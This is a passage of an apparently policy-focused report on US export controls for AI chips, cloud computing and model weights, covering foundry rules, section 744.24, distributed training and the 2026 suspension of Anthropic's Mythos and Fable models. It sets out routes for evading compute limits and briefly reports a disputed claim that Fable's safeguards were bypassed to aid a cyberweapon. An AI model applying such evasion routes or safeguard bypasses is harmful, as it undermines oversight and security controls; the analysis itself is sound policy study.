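This was possible because 7 nm production does not require EUV. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC had introduced its first 7 nm process without it in 2018. Wires that repeat every 40 nm require lines about 20 nm wide. An immersion scanner can print lines as narrow as 36 nm in one exposure, and a factory can reach about 18 nm by dividing the pattern between two exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so the factory makes fewer good chips at a higher cost.

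The node limit worked as a description, since all of SMIC's chips at 14 nm and below count as advanced-node chips under either of the logic tests. But the assumption that a factory could not reach the forbidden nodes without forbidden machines was wrong. The same scanners can make chips on both sides of the 16/14 nm line, and Chinese factories had bought many of them before October 2023, when BIS extended its list to immersion scanners. Restricting new exports also doesn't affect machines already in place, except by making spare parts and servicing harder to get.

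SMIC has continued to advance, though more slowly than its foreign competitors. In December 2025 TechInsights reported that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor was made with a newer SMIC process, N+3, the most advanced it had seen from China. It judged the process considerably less dense than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung had introduced in 2020. The controls seem to have had more effect on how many advanced chips China can make than on whether it can make them. This is consistent with the estimate that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite, which puts Huawei's production capacity at a small and shrinking share of Nvidia's. But export controls are only one possible cause, since Nvidia's suppliers were also expanding very quickly.

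### A presumption for foundries

A Chinese company can avoid the limits of Chinese factories by having a foreign foundry make its chips. Huawei has been unable to do this openly since 2020, when US rules cut it off from TSMC. But in October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a die made by TSMC. Press reports traced the design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business with Huawei. The following month, the US government ordered TSMC by letter to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips made at 7 nm and below.

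The January 2025 rule replaced this kind of private instruction with public criteria. Explaining the rule, BIS wrote that the danger of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical". That month it also added 16 companies in China and Singapore, including Sophgo, to the Entity List.

Before then, foundries had relied on a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges an exporter to investigate. It applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, which the red flag did not cover, could still meet the thresholds of entry 3A090. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Foundries often could not check a chip's performance themselves. Their contracts might forbid them to study a customer's design files, and even with the files, the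 speed of a finished chip is difficult to work out.

BIS therefore looked for facts that a foundry can verify. A foundry knows which process it is using, and it can estimate the transistor count with help from the company that packages the chip. Neither fact measures AI performance, since a phone processor and an AI chip may be made on the same process and may both contain tens of billions of transistors. BIS accepted this cruder test because it does not depend on the customer's honesty.

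Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company that exports a logic chip must presume that the chip is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a if it has non-planar transistors or is made at a node of 16/14 nm or smaller. The presumption does not apply to other exporters, such as a shop that exports laptops. There were originally three ways to overcome the presumption, and the last column of the table shows what remains after November 2026 for designers in the countries discussed below.

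| Who vouches for the chip | What they must state | Still available to designers in the affected countries? |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | That its TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a | Yes, for designers that qualify |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and Group D:5 | That the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | No |
| An approved packaging company | That the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | No |

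The limit of 30 billion transistors rises in later years for chips without HBM. The count covers every advanced logic die in the package, so splitting a 40-billion-transistor chip into two dies does not bring it under the limit. For a quick estimate, the foundry multiplies the die's area by the maximum transistor density of its process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, any die smaller than 300 square millimetres is below the 30 billion limit.

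This usually overstates the true number, because designers do not fill the whole die at maximum density. Nvidia's A100, for example, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or some 66 million per square millimetre. An overestimate is harmless for a small chip, because if it is below 30 billion, the true number is too. In close cases the foundry may count the transistors from the design file.

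One paragraph of the note to 3A090.a appears to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it requires foundries to presume that packages with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors are controlled under 3A090.a. The explanation accompanying the rule applies the presumption to packages that exceed the limit, which is the only reading that makes sense.

For approved designers, BIS relies on the company's record instead of a measurement. The January 2025 rule named 33 of them, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek, after officials reviewed factors such as their ownership and compliance history. A data sheet from one of these companies is enough to show that a chip is outside 3A090.a. The rule also named 24 approved packaging companies.

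Authorised designers hold that status temporarily. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, with no parent company in Macau or Group D:5. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The foundry completes a questionnaire on each designer, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

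Originally, a designer seeking this status after 13 April 2026 would also have had to apply for approval, and its authorised status would have ended 180 days after it applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026.

### What changed in November 2026

The two routes based on transistor counts did not depend on where the designer was. A company in China, or a shell company it controlled in Southeast Asia, could have a chip with 29 billion transistors made in Taiwan or South Korea, and an approved packaging company could clear it. The rule of 19 November 2026 closed these routes to some designers. Whether a designer is affected depends on where it is or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster.

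The most detailed account is 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean trade newspaper. The change affects designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or the five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, for which the same rule added a chip licence requirement. The only route left to them is through an approved or authorised designer. 이 says the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting AI chips into pieces that stay below the transistor limit. BIS said in its summary that the change gives the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

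Chinese designers may no longer have any way to overcome the presumption. Under the January 2025 criteria, a company with its headquarters or parent in Macau or Group D:5 cannot be approved or authorised. If those criteria still apply, a foreign foundry needs a licence to ship a Chinese designer any logic chip made at these nodes, however slow. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a 2025 phone processor that TSMC makes at 3 nm, has 19 billion transistors by Xiaomi's count, and under the old text that count alone could have overcome the presumption.

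Designers in the five added countries can still seek approval, but those headquartered there cannot use the temporary authorised status, because none of the five belongs to the groups that qualify. 이 reports that smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count routes. A start-up in Malaysia that designs a 12 nm chip for security cameras must now pass a review in Washington, or its foundry must apply for a licence, even if the chip has only a billion transistors. South Korean companies could also lose business from the change, since Samsung and five others are among the 24 approved packaging companies whose assurance is no longer enough for these customers.

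## Single chips, clusters and cloud access

Entry 3A090 and the foundry presumption each describe one chip or package, so neither limits how many chips a buyer can combine. *Where the Chips Fall*, an account of the US controls from 2022 to 2024 by the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that when BIS wrote the October 2022 rule, it underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. GAO had made much the same criticism of the old computer limits.

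The obvious remedy is to limit the total across chips. The United States has tried this several times, and each time officials had to decide which chips count toward it.

| Rule | What officials add up | Limit | In H100s | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer end-use control | Machines within 41,600 cubic feet | 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits | About 1,500 | Since October 2022 |
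| Executive Order 14110 | Machines in one data centre on a fast network | 10^20 operations per second | About 101,000 at 16 bits | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Diffusion rule, country allocation | Chips sent to one country | 790,000,000 TPP | About 50,000 | Never enforced |
| Diffusion rule, yearly exception | Chips one buyer receives in a calendar year | 26,900,000 TPP | 1,700 | Never enforced |
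| Section 744.24 | Computing power that a data centre, or a linked group, supplies to certain foreign companies | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | Since 19 November 2026 |

### A supercomputer in a box

The rule that created 3A090 in October 2022 also introduced an end-use control on supercomputers, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. An exporter needs a licence for certain chips and computers if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer in Macau or a Group D:5 country. To count as a supercomputer, a system must reach at least 100 petaflops (100 × 10^15 FLOP per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume would hold 400 racks of BIS's example size.

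The volume sets the cluster's boundary, so nobody has to add up every machine a company owns. It is much larger than a 100-petaflop cluster needs. About 1,500 H100s reach that speed, and at 32 chips to a rack they take up fewer than 50 of the 400 spaces. An operator could avoid meeting the definition by putting no more than three chips in each space, but would have to pay for a mostly empty building and a lot of cable.

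The choice of bit length is a bigger weakness, as it was in Wassenaar's computer limit. Nvidia cut the H800's 64-bit speed to about 1 trillion operations per second, so only the 32-bit test matters for a cluster of H800s, and an operator could install nearly 3,000 of them before the cluster counted as a supercomputer. Nvidia's B300 does about 75 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the limit under the same test is some 2,600 B300s, with an aggregate TPP of about 149 million.

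President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used a different boundary. It called for companies to report any cluster in a single data centre whose machines were joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. The order did not state a bit length. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations, so the limit was about 101,000 H100s if counted in 16-bit operations and half that if counted in 8-bit ones. Using the 16-bit count, a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites could argue that it had no cluster to report. By September 2024, xAI was already running a cluster of 100,000 H100s, close to even the higher limit. BIS proposed detailed reporting rules that month, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before BIS had made them final.

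### Quotas for countries and buyers

The diffusion rule of January 2025 used TPP throughout. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes three tiers of countries. The first tier was close allies, and the third was Macau and the countries in Group D:5. Every other country was in the second tier and had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP, which its government could double by giving certain assurances to the United States.

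BIS needed a running total to apply these limits. Licence applicants had to add up the TPP of every chip in the order and file a separate application for each country, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints the regulations. Large cloud companies from allied countries could instead seek a general authorisation, on condition that they placed no more than a quarter of their total TPP outside those countries.

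An exception allowed small buyers to receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year. BIS set this limit across shipments from all exporters combined, and the buyer had to email the agency on reaching it. An exporter cannot know what its competitors have sold to the same customer, so only the buyer had the full figure. Exporters had to give notice before any shipment with an aggregate TPP of 3,200,000, or about 200 H100s.

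Shipments under the exception did not count towards the country's allocation, so thirty buyers that each used it in full would together have received more than the whole allocation in one year. If some of those buyers were fronts for a single owner, that owner could also have exceeded the yearly limit for one buyer, unless officials traced the ownership. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how well these limits would have worked.

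### Why renting was not exporting

All these limits applied to hardware, but a customer can use hardware without receiving it. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and the company gets the results of its calculations.

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

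This reading was reasonable when cloud customers mostly rented ordinary servers, but its effect was odd once the chips themselves needed a licence. From November 2023 a company headquartered in China needed a licence to take delivery of a single H100 in Malaysia, but could rent ten thousand of them there without one. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the early example of the Chinese company iFlyTek, which rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for buyers trying to get around the limits on physical exports.

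### Section 744.24

In Wiley's view, the rule of 19 November 2026 keeps part of the position in the advisory opinions but narrows it considerably. Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered item needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre in any foreign country that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Group D:5. The supply may be direct or indirect, so the requirement still applies if the operator supplies a Chinese customer through a reseller.

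According to Morrison Foerster, the covered items are the chips in 3A090 except separate high-bandwidth memory, the computers in 4A090 that contain those chips, related items in other entries, and the associated software and technology. A foreign-made server is covered no matter how small the American share of its value is. The H20 doesn't fall under either of the processor paragraphs in 3A090, so a data centre that has only H20s could apparently rent out any number of them.

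A seller might believe in good faith that a data centre has no Chinese customers, but the data centre could sign one a year later. BIS covers this case by defining an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, so an operator can make a transfer without moving any chips. If the operator starts to supply more than the threshold to these companies, the owner, the operator or another party to the change needs a licence, even if that party had no role in the original export.

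Under the rule, operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The deadline is 17 February 2027, and shipments already on their way on 19 November may arrive until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. The threatened penalty suggests that BIS's power over a foreign operator that already owns its chips lies in restricting future exports, because such an operator can ignore a demand from the US government but will want the next generation of chips.

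The rule's new licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries depends on the destination, not the customer, and applies even to a single chip. A data centre in Johor may therefore need a licence for its chips regardless of who rents them, while one in Tokyo needs a licence only if its customers bring it within section 744.24. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the requirement after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Exporters that use the exemption for buyers with a US headquarters or parent must file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

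It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to customers combined. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to supplies to "companies". If five unrelated Chinese customers each rent 200 H100s from a data centre, their combined 1,000 is over the threshold, but each customer is far below it. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the counting method to be among the main subjects.

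### What fits under the threshold

Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. It takes 214 of Nvidia's B300 chips to reach the threshold, so three racks of 72 exceed it. One draft AI treaty sets its own threshold at 16 H100s.

The first step in calculating how much training this allows is to divide 12,000,000 by 16 bits, which gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. No cluster sustains its peak speed. Meta reported using 38 to 43 per cent of its chips' peak when training Llama 3.1, so 40 per cent is a fair assumption, which gives 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

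| Training compute | Time with 16-bit arithmetic | Time with 8-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The 8-bit column assumes the same utilisation, which is harder to achieve in practice. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.788 million H800 hours, which would take a cluster of 758 H800s about five months. A Chinese company could therefore repeat the best-known Chinese training run of 2024 in a foreign data centre without a licence for that data centre. It could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. It could not reach 10^26 FLOP at one site in any useful time, and frontier developers passed that level some time ago.

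The threshold is less consistent for newer chips. The B300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, and 214 B300s do about a third fewer 8-bit operations per second than 758 H100s. A customer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic therefore gets less computing power under the limit from B300s than from H100s.

BIS also describes its target as a "significant volume" of computing power, but TPP measures speed. A customer that rents 2,000 H100s for a week is well over the threshold and can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training. One that rents 750 for a year is under the threshold but can do nearly twenty times as much. A limit in chip-hours would rank the two customers by how much training they can do. But an exporter can find out a data centre's capacity before shipping, whereas it would have to predict how long each customer will stay.

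### Several providers, or several sites

A company that wants 7,000 H100s can rent 700 from each of ten unrelated providers. Each provider then supplies less than 12,000,000 TPP, although the customer has more than nine times that amount in total. The diffusion rule made the buyer report its total from all sellers. But section 744.24 counts what a data centre supplies, and a provider has no ordinary way to learn what its customers rent from its competitors.

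A single operator has less room to stay under the limit by splitting chips between sites, because the limit applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings on one campus are an easy case. A harder one is the system WhiteFibre began selling in October 2026, which uses 12 strands of optical fibre to join two data centres 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). If Chinese customers rented 400 H100s at each site, neither site would exceed the threshold, but the two together would.

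Under the 2023 executive order these would have counted as two clusters, because the machines were not in one data centre. BIS's definition depends on how the sites work together, not where they are, which suits the way companies now build. WhiteFibre links sites for commercial reasons, because power, land and planning permission limit the size of a single campus. Microsoft gave a similar reason in November 2025, when it connected a new AI site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin.

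The same breadth creates a problem for ordinary cloud companies. Nearly all of them balance work between sites and keep copies of data in more than one, so a provider's thirty data centres could count as a single linked one under the rule. A few dozen H100s rented to Chinese customers at each site would then exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. This may reduce a provider's legal risk, but the customer could still combine the separate pieces itself.

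### Training across distant sites

Whether that customer gains anything depends on the workload. Slow links hold back ordinary training because the chips exchange results after every small step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own full copy of the model for perhaps several hundred steps. The sites then exchange and average the changes to their weights and resume training from the shared result.

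For example, a model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Sending that much data over a link of 10 gigabits per second takes 112 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange that much data after every step, the chips wait for more than 90 per cent of the time. If the sites exchange it only after every 500 steps, the chips wait for about 2 per cent of the time.

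The averaging can make training less effective, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Charles and colleagues at Google tested this on models of up to 10 billion weights in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), and found that the method became more competitive with ordinary training as models grew. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, had used a version of the method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, on machines on three continents. The company reported that the machines spent 83 per cent of their time computing, compared with 96 per cent when all were in the United States.

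These runs were small. INTELLECT-1 took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Volunteers trained Covenant-72B over the ordinary internet, and its developers described it in March 2026. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text, which comes to about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. A single cluster at the November threshold could do that much computation in 18 days, so neither project shows a company getting around the limit by distributing its training.

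They do show that distance is not the obstacle. A well-funded company would have an easier task than the volunteers, because it could rent ten similar sites, each with 750 H100s and reliable links. If it lost nothing to the averaging, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days instead of 13 months, but it would still need more than a year to reach 10^26. An aggregate limit is therefore much weaker against a skilled customer with many providers, though it still makes the largest runs slow and awkward.

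A lawyer for BIS could argue that ten such sites are linked data centres, since they share one workload over a network. But the customer would have created the link, and the operators might not know about it. The regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator can't simply avoid asking. Regular large transfers to nine other clusters would be a warning sign for a provider that monitors its traffic, although exchanges only every hour or so look much like backups.

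### Running models instead of training them

Section 744.24 applies to inference as much as to training. BIS justifies the threshold by the power needed for "training or running" advanced models.

But inference is much easier to divide. Each copy of a model serves its own users and needs no contact with the other copies, so a company can run one group of servers in Japan and another in Norway without any special method. A threshold for each data centre therefore inconveniences the customer more than it limits their total capacity. Even at a single site, 758 H100s running at 20 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed could generate about a million tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model, enough for some 100,000 simultaneous users at ten tokens per second each.

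Some training can be spread out in the same way, because the machines that generate answers for reinforcement learning don't have to be near one another. In 2025, contributors in many places generated the answers for training Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond to the rule by training at home and running their models overseas.

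### Reasons and objections

BIS presents the control as "a logical extension" of the one on deliveries to companies based in Group D:5 or Macau. It says rented computing power could help develop weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, and support cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the aim is to align the rules for remote access with those for physical shipment.

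The same release says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The objection is to the procedure, but it also matters for the drafting, because BIS employs the engineers who would normally test a phrase like "linked data centers" against real networks.

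Morrison Foerster says BIS, in the rule, makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Operators had relied on the advisory opinions, and BIS's guidance of May 2026 had offered some reassurance to bona fide operators of existing facilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, a commentator's newsletter, likewise argues that renting through Malaysia was mostly a system the US government had chosen, for good reasons. This history matters to a bank or builder deciding whether the next arrangement will last, but it does not mean the government should have left the gap open.

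The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* raises a commercial objection to an earlier proposal to restrict remote access. It accepts that such limits would probably hinder foreign adversaries but expects them to slow AI development in the United States as well. China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

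### First effects and the remote access bill

Companies reacted well before the February deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article of 4 December, cites press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

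These effects go well beyond renting to Chinese companies above 12,000,000 TPP. A Malaysian data centre with only Malaysian customers also has to wait for its servers if the manufacturer stops all deliveries. Some of these effects may last only while exporters prepare licence applications, and the licensing record will show how many were temporary.

Chips that have disappeared are not counted toward any aggregate limit. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 with its share of the server and cooling, that equals roughly a million H100s. Their public evidence is a large mismatch between Taiwanese and Chinese trade figures for servers, though they acknowledge that ordinary machines account for part of it. Even if the true number were a tenth of their estimate, it would be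 more than a hundred times the November threshold.

Section 744.24 also does not apply to chips delivered within the United States, because such deliveries are not exports. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

Congress could change this with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service. Remote access could then require a licence, wherever the chips are and whoever shipped them. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* names two Republicans and two Democrats behind the Senate version. The bill was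 still pending in early December.

The Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis than the current route through hardware transfers, but BIS would still have to decide whose use to add together. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that cloud providers will need to check their customers as banks do. Only the customer knows its total use when it rents from ten providers, but officials could calculate that total if every provider reported its large customers to the same agency.

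## Model weights as a listed item

Limits on chips and data centres do not stop anyone from copying a finished model. In January 2025 BIS therefore added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the US control list, and defined which weights it covers by the amount of computation used in training. This is the only attempt so far to list weights by a measurable parameter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department controlled two models by name.

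### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. To show exporters how to count, BIS worked through a simple network layer that connects I inputs to O outputs and so has N = I × O weights. Running one piece of data through the layer takes N multiply-accumulate steps, or 2N FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. For D pieces of data, the total is:

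training compute = 6 × N × D

Training a model with a trillion weights reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens if the model uses all its weights for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the threshold.

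The total included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks, but not collecting and sorting the data. BIS also tried to account for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. If more than a tenth of the operations used unpublished data from a single model, the exporter had to add the operations that produced those data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the exporter also had to add the operations that trained it.

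| Weights | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|
| Closed model, 10^26 operations or more | Yes, unless the rising floor excluded it |
| Published model, any amount of training | No |
| Published model that someone has trained further | Only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training total, whichever was higher |
| Closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model | No |

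The further-training rule let companies adapt open models without a licence. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and a hospital group adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. The total is over 10^26, but the addition is within the allowance, so the group may export the result. (BIS gave the allowance as 2 × 10^25 in its explanation and 2.5 × 10^25 in the entry itself.)

The last row of the table is a compute threshold that would rise as open models improved. Closed models trained with less compute would not be controlled, because BIS reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model when a better one is freely available. To set the threshold, officials would compare models on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" and work out how much compute the most efficient published methods needed to match the best open model. To give exporters certainty, the threshold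 could not fall when methods improved.

This floor did not do what BIS intended. If an open model had matched the best closed ones after only 4 × 10^24 operations, using methods its developer published, the floor would have been 4 × 10^24 and would have excluded only models that the main threshold already excluded. A company would still have needed a licence to export a weaker, less efficiently trained closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations. Efficient open models were therefore the least likely to raise the floor, and Chinese companies were already publishing them when the rule came out.

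### Licences and secure storage

The licence requirement applied worldwide. Officials would presume approval for the United States' 18 closest partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for everywhere else. The requirement also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, so a company in Abu Dhabi with a cluster of Nvidia chips could not have avoided it by training at home.

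Companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could use an exception to keep weights in most other countries if they stored them securely. AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists the conditions. The weights had to be on machines that held no other organisation's data, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow interface on that connection, such as one for asking the model questions.

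Transferring a one-terabyte model over six months requires a rate of about 63 kilobytes per second, or roughly 16,000 tokens of text per second. A popular model exceeds that in normal use, so the rate limit would have put most commercial services in the stricter category.

BIS did not restrict access to a running model, so foreign customers could still use it through apps or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. American AI companies could also let their foreign employees work with the weights in the United States without a licence.

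### Why BIS counted operations

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the quantity of data and the compute. Researchers disagreed about how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data, but generally agreed that more compute gives better results when the design stays the same. Compute is also a practical measure because developers set a budget for it before training, so they know in advance whether they will need a licence.

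BIS chose 10^26 operations partly because of foreign availability, a test used in the earlier computer controls. Weights of models below that threshold were already stored around the world, and foreign developers had comparable ones. Officials expected the next generation of models, at 10^26 and above, to make it much easier to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

They chose a presumption of denial because a single leak could be permanent. A terrorist group with a copy would keep the model's full abilities and could more easily remove the safeguards that make a public chatbot refuse dangerous requests.

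BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. Small companies had built leading translation services on them, and independent researchers used them to study safety. No open model was then known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability if they appeared.

### Unenforced but still law

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. But 4E091 remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

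A year later, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the diffusion rule was still in force despite that announcement. Commerce had argued that the announcement was only a first step towards rescission and a matter of internal discretion. GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but held that a blanket promise not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress, which could then have voted to overturn it.

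After the decision, Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case under the 2018 Act, and advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the rule. BIS ended the uncertainty about future exports on 19 November 2026 by removing the regulations that had implemented the rule. 4E091 had legally bound exporters for 18 months, but nobody enforced it during that time, so there are no licence decisions to show how the entry would have worked.

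### Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

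The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor's analysis, attributes the government's version to David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its faults. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

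On 26 June the department exempted Mythos from the requirement for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter granting the exemption, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), left Fable's status unchanged. Commerce ended the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

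### Is using a model an export?

The letter raised a legal question that 4E091 had avoided. A person who sends a prompt to Fable gets text back, while the weights stay on the server. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might claim to control: the weights, the dangerous content of particular answers, and any use of the model.

Weights fit export law best, since someone would need them to run a copy of the model. But a control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the safeguards. It would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

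Models' answers are a plausible target because the regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for a cyberweapon. However, the letter named whole models and did not specify which answers or controlled items were at issue.

To control every use, Commerce had to treat access as a "release" of technology. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The case for the government, as the export lawyer Loveless gives it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software. The government could also point to distillation. If a rival can reproduce a model's abilities from enough of its answers, selling answers may transfer much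 of what the weights contain.

The objections are stronger. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself release it. The essay also notes that the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers read and write, but not the object code that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly recover the source code from the object code. It argues that a chatbot's answers should likewise not count as a release just because someone could use them to distill the model. Mayer Brown adds that Congress would hardly be considering the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power to regulate remote access.

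Entry 4E091 was still in force at the time of the letter, as GAO had found a month earlier. The Harvard Law Review essay wrongly assumes that the entry was removed in May 2025 and that Commerce therefore had no list entry to use. But 4E091 would have been little help, because it covered model weights and BIS had deliberately left API access uncontrolled.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority and that a model's output is informational material, which Congress protects from some trade sanctions. Commerce dropped the requirement a week later, which gave the court less reason to settle the question.

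### Acting without published criteria

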